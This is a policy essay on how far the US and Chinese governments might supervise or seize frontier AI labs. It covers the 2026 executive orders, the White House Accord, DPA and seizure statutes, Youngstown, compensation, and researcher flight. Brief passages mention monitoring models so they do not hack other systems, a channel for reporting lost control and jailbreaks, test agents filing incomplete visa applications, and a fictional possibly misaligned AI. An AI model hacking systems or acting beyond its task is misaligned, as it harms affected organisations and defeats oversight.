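Four developments could speed up the process. A model could cross a widely recognised threshold, for example in hacking, biology or autonomous research. Officials could learn too late about a major training run or a jump in ability. Armed forces could come to rely on a model for targeting or strategic warning, and would then want guaranteed access and the right to override the supplier. Finally, there could be a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

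Labs help to bring about the first of these when they describe their own products as dangerous. A company that withholds a model from the public because of its capabilities has accepted the main premise behind state control. Several AI executives have compared AI with nuclear weapons, which has a similar effect. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the comparison, though his company has a commercial interest in selling AI chips. He says that he recommends the chips to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody".

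The review expects government involvement to stop short of ownership because the labs are so entangled with cloud contracts, chip orders, energy deals and consumer products. It expects them to become like defence contractors, with private owners, classified work, security-cleared staff and an obligation to put the government first in an emergency. Some politicians are keeping government ownership open as an option. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, which the review interprets as early contingency planning.

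### Testing by consent

The first stage began mostly by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, evaluate their models, and xAI, Google and Microsoft later did the same. The department took down its web page about the three new participants shortly after publishing it, which suggests the policy was unsettled.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order on early access that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the intelligence services a larger role. Officials develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and defends government networks, then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The 30 days of early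 access apply only to covered models, and the developer may work with officials to choose which other partners get a model before the public.

An earlier draft had called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had also publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a new medicine off the market, but both the May draft and the June order ruled out that kind of power over AI.

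The order gives no one a veto over a model's release. Participation is voluntary, and a company that takes part can release its model after 30 days whatever the NSA finds. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. This is unsurprising, since it requires little of them and might help them avoid stricter rules.

The institutions created under the order could still remain if companies stopped consenting to it. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how much it sets up, including the NSA's tests and a review period before release. A later president who wanted to make approval compulsory would already have much of this system in place and would mainly need the legal authority. Expectations may change before the law does. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials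 already expect early access to important models and constant consultation around launches, and the suspension of two Anthropic models later in June gave them reason to take those expectations seriously.

A national security memorandum of the same month puts financial pressure on companies. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it directs the heads of defence, intelligence and other agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy. Waivers can last at most a year. This pressure is weaker than a power to command, because a lab can escape it by giving up government work, but it grows with every contract the lab signs.

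### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he told the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The accord's name is misleading because "super intelligence" in these documents covers ordinary AI products as well as systems far beyond human ability.

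The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control they promised. Technical staff monitor models during training and use, checking in particular that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team tests whether the monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator tests it again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

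These are sensible safeguards against careless management, but they give the state almost no authority. Any power the accord shifts goes from chief executives to their own boards. The companies hire the auditors, and the accord doesn't name a government auditor or a common testing method. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it adds no regulatory requirements. Trump calls it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

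The White House added deadlines after a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It said the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The accord provides no penalty for missing a deadline, though doing so would embarrass a company.

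The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had announced on 4 October, represented the administration in those talks. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

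According to Hindustan Times, Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, are also members, and David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also names the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

Several of the people now supervising the technology industry come from it or from finance, and they may be reluctant to take companies away from their investors. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and has pointed to its methods as a model. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael was an executive at Uber, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

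Still, the security agencies hold the more important posts. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run the working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is building the system through which labs will warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If it works as planned, a defence official will run the channel labs use to tell the government they have lost control of something.

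The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to report to Trump. The report is to cover AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. In early December it was still working out the details of the accord with the companies.

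Compulsory reporting is the power most likely to come out of this. In an interview reported by MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said he wants Americans to see the government as "the cop on the beat". He gave the example of Anthropic AI agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. He said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and prevent a repetition. A legal duty to report would complete the first of the three stages, but it would not let Clayton stop a training run.

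The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases and deal with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its main targets are foreign agents, criminal organisations and fraud, though a company under government investigation would probably be more reluctant to refuse the government a favour.

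Everything in this section so far rests on consent or on the president's authority over his own officials. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Without one, a later president could dissolve the Force in a day or just as easily give it a much more aggressive task.

### Public shares in private labs

On 5 June Trump said that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea of a partnership "a beautiful thing". Three days earlier, Bernie Sanders had announced the bill for his public fund, which would take a half stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time tax payable in shares. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Sam Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before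 this, and that OpenAI had formally proposed a public wealth fund in April.

The proposals sound alike but would affect a founder's control very differently. A fund that only paid dividends to citizens would leave that control alone, but Sanders also wants voting rights and board seats. If the fund's shares carried ordinary votes, it could block any decision that needs a majority, and it would need very few private allies to replace the management. Whoever appointed the fund's directors might then hold as much power over the lab as a minister does over a state-owned company, without the government using force.

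Government stakes in companies are less unusual than they were. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, that the Trump administration already holds stakes in about 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel and the mining firm MP Materials. Government investment could also weaken a lab's resistance, because a company that needs public money to keep training models will find it harder to refuse the government. OpenAI internally projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to reports in June.

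By early December, no stake in a leading lab had come out of these talks, so they have changed nobody's power yet.

### Officers, directors and engineers

Some links between the labs and the armed forces look like the milder version of the takeover scenario. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir and the chief product officer of OpenAI. They serve as part-time advisers.

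Executives who serve as Army reserve officers have to follow lawful orders on duty, but those orders concern the Army's work. A general cannot order a reservist to change his company's release plans. If anything, the executives may influence the Army, because their advice on technology can shape its ideas about what it needs to buy.

Former officials have also joined company boards. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA, became a director of OpenAI in 2024. Some people online wondered whether the government had pressed the company to appoint him, but the only evidence they offered was the timing. He has one vote among several, and his duties as a director are to OpenAI. In September 2024 the company gave its board's safety committee, which included Nakasone, the authority to delay a launch. This authority lets the committee overrule managers, but the company can take it back.

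The third link is the closest to the technology. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China, and the agency is said to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. People who do such work generally need security clearances, which the government grants and revokes. Officials can therefore choose which of the company's employees see the most sensitive uses of its model, and the founders might not be among them.

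A security clearance gives the state power over people and information, but not command of the company. It matters more because the state may come to depend on the company. Once a spy agency has built its operations around one supplier's model and engineers, it has much more to lose if that supplier changes its mind, and military dependence is one of the things that can lead a government to demand the right to override a supplier's decisions.

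### How China steers its labs

The Chinese government could probably nationalize its AI labs overnight, but it has little need to. It already registers models, reviews companies' cybersecurity and data, influences who gets computing power, and directs state-owned enterprises to form partnerships with private firms. Party officials can also tell a company what they expect. The Cairo Review calls the result state steering.

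Beijing has good reasons to supervise its AI labs without seizing them. China's best labs depend on young engineers who could work elsewhere, on open research, on paying customers and on fierce competition between cities. Officials can force a lab to cooperate, but that will not make its researchers come up with good ideas. A nationalized lab might get all the chips it needed and still fall behind because its best people had left and the rest spent too much time writing reports for ministries. Chinese policy documents devote much space to attracting talent and supporting private firms, which suggests that officials understand this danger.

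The Chinese state supports and oversees AI companies by pushing its own enterprises to invest in computing centres, buying AI services, setting technical standards and evaluating models. It might go further if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious accident or political unrest, or if war threatened over Taiwan. It might also do so if it saw evidence of a dangerous American breakthrough or discovered that labs were training models on foreign computers it could not monitor. Even then, it would probably tighten licences, place more party officials inside the company and take control of its computers before attempting a takeover.

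China and America are more alike in this respect than either likes to think. The review finds no evidence that Chinese labs have become deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas the Pentagon and American spy agencies use models from several leading labs. Chinese analysts treat those ties as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a company's values. American analysts often say that Chinese labs are effectively state-owned. If each country mistakes the other's supervision for a weapons programme, both may tighten supervision of their own labs.

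### Supervision can do harm without seizure

Measures short of ownership have drawbacks that a formal takeover might not, though a founder might accept them with relief because they leave the company standing. A government that nationalized a lab would have to announce it, pay for it and probably defend it in court. But it can pressure a company through contracts, clearances and phone calls without a vote or a court ruling, and often without the public finding out.

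David Sacks made a related objection to Sanders's plan. He wrote that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already happening, and that America might beat China only to end up with something like China's system of social control. But that fusion doesn't require public ownership, because a private company that depends on the government for contracts, power and permission to export also has reasons to help the government watch people.

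Supervision could also hurt American AI companies commercially, because foreign governments and businesses that see Washington delay or withdraw models for secret reasons may prefer open Chinese ones, which they can download and keep. That would weaken the American lead that supervision was meant to protect. Improvised decisions make this worse. The Cairo Review found that in 2026 it was still unclear who had the authority to settle a dispute over a release, with cloud companies, spy agencies and White House officials all involved. It predicts that the confusion will lead to more formal powers, which is probably right, because neither the companies nor the officials can plan around the confusion.

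### How likely a seizure remains

The review judges that neither America nor China is close to formal nationalization, though both are much closer to treating labs as national assets than they were two years ago. It gives no probability. The arrangements of 2026 mostly support this judgment. When officials have wanted something from the labs, they have usually asked for it, and even their harshest measure of the year, the suspension of Anthropic's two models, did not change who owned the company.

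A year of caution is weak evidence of what a government would do in a crisis, though, and in the best-known story about one, the outcome falls between supervision and seizure. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional lab called OpenBrain. Early in 2027, a memo suggests nationalizing the lab. Industry leaders warn the president that this would destroy what makes it valuable, so he settles for stricter security terms in its defence contract. That autumn, the press learns that the lab's newest AI may be misaligned. The government then puts its own people on a joint committee that manages the company. It also plans to replace the chief executive, but drops the plan when employees protest.

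In this story, OpenBrain keeps its name and its CEO, but he can no longer decide alone whether to continue. The story is fiction by people who expect very fast progress, and it is not evidence of how often real governments would behave this way. But it gives a plausible account of how military oversight might begin, when the government is frightened and the company is still too useful to break up.

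Whether governments stop at supervision depends largely on what AI can do when officials first become frightened. If systems that can do many ordinary jobs arrive several years before systems that can do AI research, governments will have time to bring the largest data centres under their control gradually, and seizure may never seem necessary. If one system can do both, the first clear warning may come when the lab is already widening its lead over everyone else. Officials would then have to decide within weeks what to do, with whatever powers they already had.

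## What a government can lawfully take, and what it cannot compel

No American statute lets a president take over an entire AI company, but several laws apply to parts of one, such as its customer orders, buildings, exports, patents and dealings with foreigners. Officials who wanted a full takeover quickly would have to combine these laws, ask Congress for a new one, or act first and defend themselves in court afterwards.

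### The Defense Production Act

People who talk about seizing a lab usually mention the Defense Production Act (DPA), which is poorly suited to the job. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the DPA's three surviving parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts for materials and services and fill them before other orders. It also covers allocation, in which officials decide how to divide a scarce supply among users. Title III pays for new capacity through loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and lets officials make voluntary agreements with industry.

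To issue an order under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president need only consider it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting normal supply. Advanced AI chips could plausibly meet that test.

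A priority order under the Defense Production Act works best on a company that already sells what the government wants. Officials could make a lab serve the Pentagon's requests before a bank's. It is much less clear that they could make the lab build something new, such as a version of its model that no longer refuses certain tasks. This is why lawyers were puzzled when the Department of War threatened in February 2026 to use the act against Anthropic. According to The Cairo Review, President Biden's 2023 order on AI also relied on the act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters.

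Title II of the original act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with the powers to set prices and wages and to settle labour disputes, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who used today's DPA to confiscate a lab's weights would therefore be claiming a power that lapsed more than seventy years ago.

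The rest of the act expires regularly too. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, and it lapsed as recently as October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to 30 September 2026. An August draft of a stopgap spending bill, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. He evidently considered the act in force on 22 October, when he used it to support oil production, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. By early December the White House budget office was preparing another stopgap, to 31 March, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda,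 Unfinished Approps* (2026).

If the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies cannot sign new contracts with priority status, but the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* argues that they may still be able to place priority orders under existing contracts. A lapse would therefore give less protection to a lab with a large government contract than to a lab without one.

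A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031 and let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Since the president can declare a national emergency himself, he could still use Title I by signing a declaration first. The bill had no Senate counterpart by mid-August.

### Laws that still allow the seizure of a plant

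Two lesser-known statutes do allow the government to take possession of private facilities. *Utilization of industry*, a 1948 section of the U.S. Code, applies in peacetime and requires no emergency. It lets the president order articles or materials whose purchase Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission. The president may place the order with anyone who runs "a plant, mine, or other facility" that can produce them or could readily be converted to do so.

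If the order is worth more than $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees of both chambers and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. The section also lets either chamber block the order by resolution, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber cannot veto executive action this way. Congress could therefore probably delay an order more easily than stop it.

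A company that receives an order must give it the priority the president sets. If the company refuses, delivers late, supplies the wrong quality or quantity, or won't accept the price, the president can take immediate possession of the facility and have a government agency run it. The government must pay a fair rent. Executives who wilfully refuse to give the order that priority commit a felony and face up to three years in prison.

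A frontier lab would have good arguments that the section does not apply to it. In 1948 "articles or materials" meant things like shells and engine parts, whereas a lab mostly sells access to a model, which is a service. The DPA expressly covers services, and this section doesn't. A model that also drafts letters for accountants is hardly something Congress bought exclusively for the armed forces, though a special military version might be. The section also gives the government possession of a facility "of such person", which could be a problem for the government if the lab rents its computers from another company.

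The second statute, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, has no 60-day wait. The head of any department, acting for the president, can order necessary products from a company and seize a plant that makes or could readily make "arms or ammunition, parts thereof, or necessary supplies for the armed forces". The statute applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent" and defines neither phrase.

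That vagueness matters in 2026 because the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February. A president's lawyers could say that the country has been in a time of war since then. The company would answer that Congress declared no war and that its chatbot isn't needed to fight this conflict. A judge might well be reluctant to tell a president during a conflict that the country is not at war, so the company's stronger argument is probably that a trained model is neither ammunition nor a supply. An older naval provision in the U.S. Code also lets the government take all or part of a factory from an owner who refuses orders for ships or war material.

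These laws allow temporary possession in return for rent. They don't transfer shares or oblige anyone to keep working in the building. A lab's founders could lose the use of a data centre for a year and still own the company that built the model.

### Powers to silence, block and freeze

Other laws are better at stopping a lab than at making it work for the state. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, officials can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. But the office can act only on patent applications, so it can't restrict a training method that a lab keeps as a trade secret, which labs already have commercial reasons to do.

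Under export controls, the Commerce Department can forbid a company to send technology abroad without a licence. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, which is how the June directive on two Anthropic models could affect the company's own staff. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the usual rules on challenging agencies in court, so a lab has few quick remedies. But the department can use this power only to restrict who may have a model, not to order the lab to give the weights to the army.

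Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares a national emergency over an unusual threat from abroad can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Large labs have foreign investors and customers, so a determined lawyer could find such an interest. But frozen property still belongs to its owner. The act allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, and only from foreigners who had a part in the hostilities or attack.

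A government could use these powers to cut a lab off from its customers and forbid its researchers to talk, and the lab might then agree to almost anything.

### Why Truman had to give back the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could close them. The owners sued, and less than eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

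In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v Sawyer*, Justice Hugo Black wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the president's power to order the seizure of the steel mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. According to the official summary of the case, no statute authorised the seizure, even by implication, and Congress had refused to provide for seizures when it debated labour law in 1947. The justices also ruled before the owners had suffered all their losses, because the damage to a running business would be "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement".

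Two laws allowed seizures in 1952: the section on military orders, which is still in force, and the requisition power, which lapsed a year later. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either. Its lawyers had dismissed the requisition procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming", and officials facing an intelligence explosion would be very tempted to use the same excuse.

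Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authority of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority plus all that Congress can give him.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result is likely to depend on events more than on abstract theory.
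3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had already laid down other ways to deal with the problem.

### Seizing a lab with Congress and without it

If Congress passed a law that named the labs, transferred their weights and set aside the money, a takeover would fall in Jackson's first category. The companies could still dispute the price, and perhaps whether the government may dictate a model's output, but they would probably lose a challenge to the takeover itself.

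A president without such a law would try to use existing ones. Suppose the Pentagon ordered a military model, waited out the 60 days, met a refusal and occupied the lab's data centre. If a judge accepted that the model was an "article", the occupation would have a firm legal basis. Carrying off the weights, dismissing the management and running the company for other purposes would not, since the section authorises none of these. A court could place them in the third category, because Congress had set limits on seizures and the president had exceeded them.

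Without a statute, the president would have to rely on his role as commander-in-chief. His lawyers would argue that the seizure falls in the second category because Congress never considered superintelligence and its silence is not a refusal. They would add that a rival state is about to steal the system. The company's reply seems stronger. Congress has legislated on seizures many times, always with conditions, and it let the general power to requisition lapse. Truman also had a war and a plausible emergency, and the Supreme Court still ruled against him. But a judge who has just seen a classified briefing about Chinese spies may be less confident in ruling against the president than the justices were in 1952, when the case involved a familiar industry.

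*Youngstown* protects a company's ownership much better than its exclusive control of a file, so even a victory in court might come too late for the developers. After Truman lost that case, the owners got their steel mills back. But if soldiers copied a lab's weights on the first day of a takeover and the Supreme Court ruled against the government on the fifty-fifth, the company could recover its offices and its own copy, but nobody could be certain that every government copy was gone. If the system was improving quickly, officials might already have used it to train a successor.

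In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, assumes that the government can rewrite the rules when the stakes are high enough. This is probably true in the long run, but Congress would have to vote for the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so from January a Republican president would need their support. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) points out that the Democrats, in turn, will face the Senate's 60-vote threshold and a Republican in the White House. A frightening enough event could unite the parties within days. Without one, they would have to agree on a law to seize a lab when they have struggled to agree on ordinary spending.

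### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Youngstown*, Justice William Douglas reasoned from this that only Congress can authorise a seizure, because a seizure creates a debt and only Congress can raise the money to pay it.

Courts usually measure compensation by market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For a frontier lab, that is a very large sum. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) gives the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 as $1.1 trillion in ordinary annual funding, plus $350 billion that Congress would have to pass separately. Buying all of OpenAI at its target valuation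 would therefore take about 127 per cent of the ordinary request, or 97 per cent of the two together. It would also cost about 46 times the $30.4 billion that the Pentagon wanted for all its DPA programmes, and the government would still not own Anthropic or Google.

OpenAI hoped investors would accept a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but a court would not have to. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, compensation would be about 77 per cent of the ordinary request. A court would also have to decide how much of either figure reflected real prospects and how much reflected enthusiasm, without knowing whether the company's product was about to transform the economy.

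However, the government could borrow the money rather than find the whole sum in the defence budget. At an interest rate of 4.5 per cent, a debt of $1.4 trillion would cost $63 billion a year, less than 6 per cent of the Pentagon's ordinary request. Congress would have to debate spending that much, so a quiet takeover would be very difficult. But the price would hardly stop a government that feared for the country's survival and had a comfortable majority in Congress.

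Occupying a plant is far cheaper than buying a company. If a data centre is worth $2 billion, like the one that special forces veterans toured for Harris and Harris, and a fair rent is 8 per cent of its value, the government would owe $160 million a year. This gives officials a strong reason to describe whatever they do as temporary possession of a facility, even if they want the file on its servers.

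Compensation for copied weights is harder to work out. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. Much of a trade secret's value comes from nobody else having it, so a lab could claim compensation for the lost exclusivity. But the government does not have to pay before it takes property. The owner can sue afterwards, and the case may last for years.

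Threats can also lower the price the government pays. Judges generally try to ignore a fall in value that the taking itself caused, but they are less likely to compensate a company for a year of hostile speeches, delayed licences and lost contracts. Schneier and Sanders want the government to step in only after the markets have rejected the companies, which would make the purchase even cheaper. In any of these cases the money would go to shareholders. A founder might receive tens of billions of dollars but lose any say over what the system does, and compensation law does not cover that loss of control.

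### Bills that mention nationalization

Congress has so far discussed nationalizing AI only as something to study. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a discussion draft of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which mentions "potential nationalization". Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* presents the proposal mainly as a way to protect children, creators, conservatives and communities. The draft has no legal force, and senators publish such drafts to invite comment before introducing a bill.

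The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that the nearly 300-page draft would direct the Department of Energy to study nationalization. A supporter quoted in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, describes the department's role as testing the most advanced systems for strategic risks and does not mention nationalization. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the department would test models and, if superintelligence seemed likely, give Congress a list of options including public ownership.

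The wording is older than Blackburn's draft. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, used it in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. Their bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires when the new Congress begins, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

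Neither text would authorise a president to take anything. Under Jackson's scheme, a request for a study might count slightly against a president who acted alone, because it would suggest that Congress meant to make the decision itself. The proposals matter more politically than legally. Senators from both parties have backed the idea that nationalization is an option worth preparing for, and a department that had studied it for two years would have a plan ready when asked.

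### Computers that belong to somebody else

A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would not automatically get the machines that run the company's models. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google. The government would inherit the rental contracts and the very large payments due under them, and it would need Amazon and Google's cooperation to keep the models running.

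The DPA is more useful for getting computing power than it is against the lab. Cloud companies already sell computing as a service, so officials could order them to serve a national project first. Hallard thinks a new user could take over existing computers within weeks if it was able to set them up, whereas redirecting orders for new chips would take months or years. Cloud companies also serve hospitals, banks and much of the government, so taking a large share of their capacity would cause disruption far outside the AI industry.

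The cloud companies may not resist hard. The Cairo Review cites public reports that Amazon's cloud division alerted officials to a possible weakness in Anthropic's Fable model before the government restricted it, and suggests that such firms could become something like regulators of the labs. A founder might therefore lose control through a cloud provider that has government contracts to protect and no particular attachment to the lab's mission.

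American orders also do not apply abroad. The most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines, and a president can press those companies but cannot requisition them. A seized lab could run for a while on the chips already in the country, but to stay ahead for several years it would need foreign suppliers to keep delivering.

### Whether a seized lab would fall behind

The government has the least power over the staff, because it cannot order unwilling civilians to come to work and produce good ideas. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished involuntary servitude, and the statutes on seized plants leave ordinary employment law in place. Officials can offer money, appeal to patriotism, refuse clearances, make life difficult for people on visas, and punish anyone who reveals secrets.

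Hallard argues that losing its researchers would ruin a seized lab, because much of what they know is not written down. Nobody has a reliable method for building a better model. Researchers choose settings for an expensive training run partly by instinct, and when a run disappoints, they may need to analyze it closely to understand why. Particular groups of people working together do this well, in ways outsiders can't easily reproduce. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each, but still had not caught up with the best American labs when Hallard wrote in early 2026.

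Many of the most important researchers can also afford to leave, since they already have more than $10 million, and some have more than $100 million. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Some researchers chose their lab for its mission, and they would leave first if the military took charge.

In Hallard's imagined case, the damage begins before any seizure. The government demands a model without its refusals, and after a legal fight the lab delivers one, taking twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people resign within a month, probably starting with alignment researchers. Their teams reorganise, and the delays spread. Investors notice that the state can requisition the lab's secrets, so they pay less for its shares, and the lab struggles to meet computing contracts worth billions of dollars. The government rescues it in return for board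 seats and more classified work. As customers move to faster rivals, the lab loses usage data that helped improve the model. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

This is a thought experiment, as Hallard admits, and it assumes that every setback leads to the next. But there is some real evidence that staff can overrule people with formal authority. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Sam Altman and did so in 2023, but it took him back after almost all the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

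The same episode shows that the threat depends on having somewhere else to do the work. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs and had the computers they needed to continue. If the government took over only one lab, its researchers could join another in San Francisco. If it merged all the labs, researchers who left would have to join a university, move abroad or retire. Some would do so, and Hallard worries about talent moving abroad, but many would probably stay with the only project that had enough chips.

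A seized lab would also take time to fall behind. Hallard estimates that a model the government obtains today will no longer be among the best within three months and will trail well behind its competitors within a year, so a seizure would ordinarily gain the government little. In the scenario developers fear, however, the state takes a system that could give it a decisive advantage in a few months. The lab's later decline would matter little if officials had already used the system to disable everyone who might overtake it.

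Hallard raises the most serious objection to the argument, which is that every leading lab is trying to automate its own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people stops functioning if government pressure drives them to quit. One that depends on 15 executives and a large number of AI systems doing research is much more like a defence contractor, and Washington has long experience in managing those. Executives respond to board seats, investigations and the threat of personal liability. So the government might do best to wait until the lab no longer needs the people who could have quit.

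No one knows how far AI will replace the project's staff. Hallard thinks the last 50 people on the project may have judgment that no machine can replace, and may keep their power indefinitely. Anyone who stole or seized the weights would also need the surrounding software, the data and someone who knew how to use the system to build its successor. In the first weeks after a takeover, a few engineers might be able to decide whether the project continued.

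Unwritten know-how protects a lab well against an early seizure, such as one over a contract or a chatbot, but poorly once the lab's system can do most of the research. The government might still need some of the researchers. If alignment researchers leave first, as Hallard expects, the government could have a system that keeps improving and few people who can tell whether it is safe.

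## Who kept control in earlier wartime projects and seizures

American governments have taken control of other people's work many times, and it is usually possible to tell afterwards who chose the goal, who ran the daily work, and whether control came back. The scientists who built the atomic bomb lost control of the decision that mattered most to them and never regained it. Most owners whose factories the government seized in the Second World War got everything back, and many stayed in their offices throughout the seizure.

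### The physicists who went to the government

The Manhattan Project began with scientists approaching the government, not with a seizure. In early 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, asked colleagues not to publish their results so that German scientists would not see them. When that failed, according to *The Atomic Bomb*, a teaching guide to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he wrote most of the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible and that Germany might already be working on one.

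Szilard reasoned, much as the founders of the AI labs later did, that if an atomic bomb could be built, somebody would build it, and that it must not be Hitler. He needed the government because nobody else could pay for the work. The first grant, in 1940, was only $6,000, and for the next two years civilian scientists largely directed the research.

In 1942 the atomic bomb project needed enormous factories, and Roosevelt gave the job to the Army. General Leslie Groves took command that September. The Army wanted to put the scientists at the new Los Alamos laboratory in uniform, and their director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was willing. Several leading physicists refused, so the University of California employed the scientists as civilians under a government contract. They went on running the daily research, while Groves controlled the money, the sites, the factories and what each group could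 tell the others.

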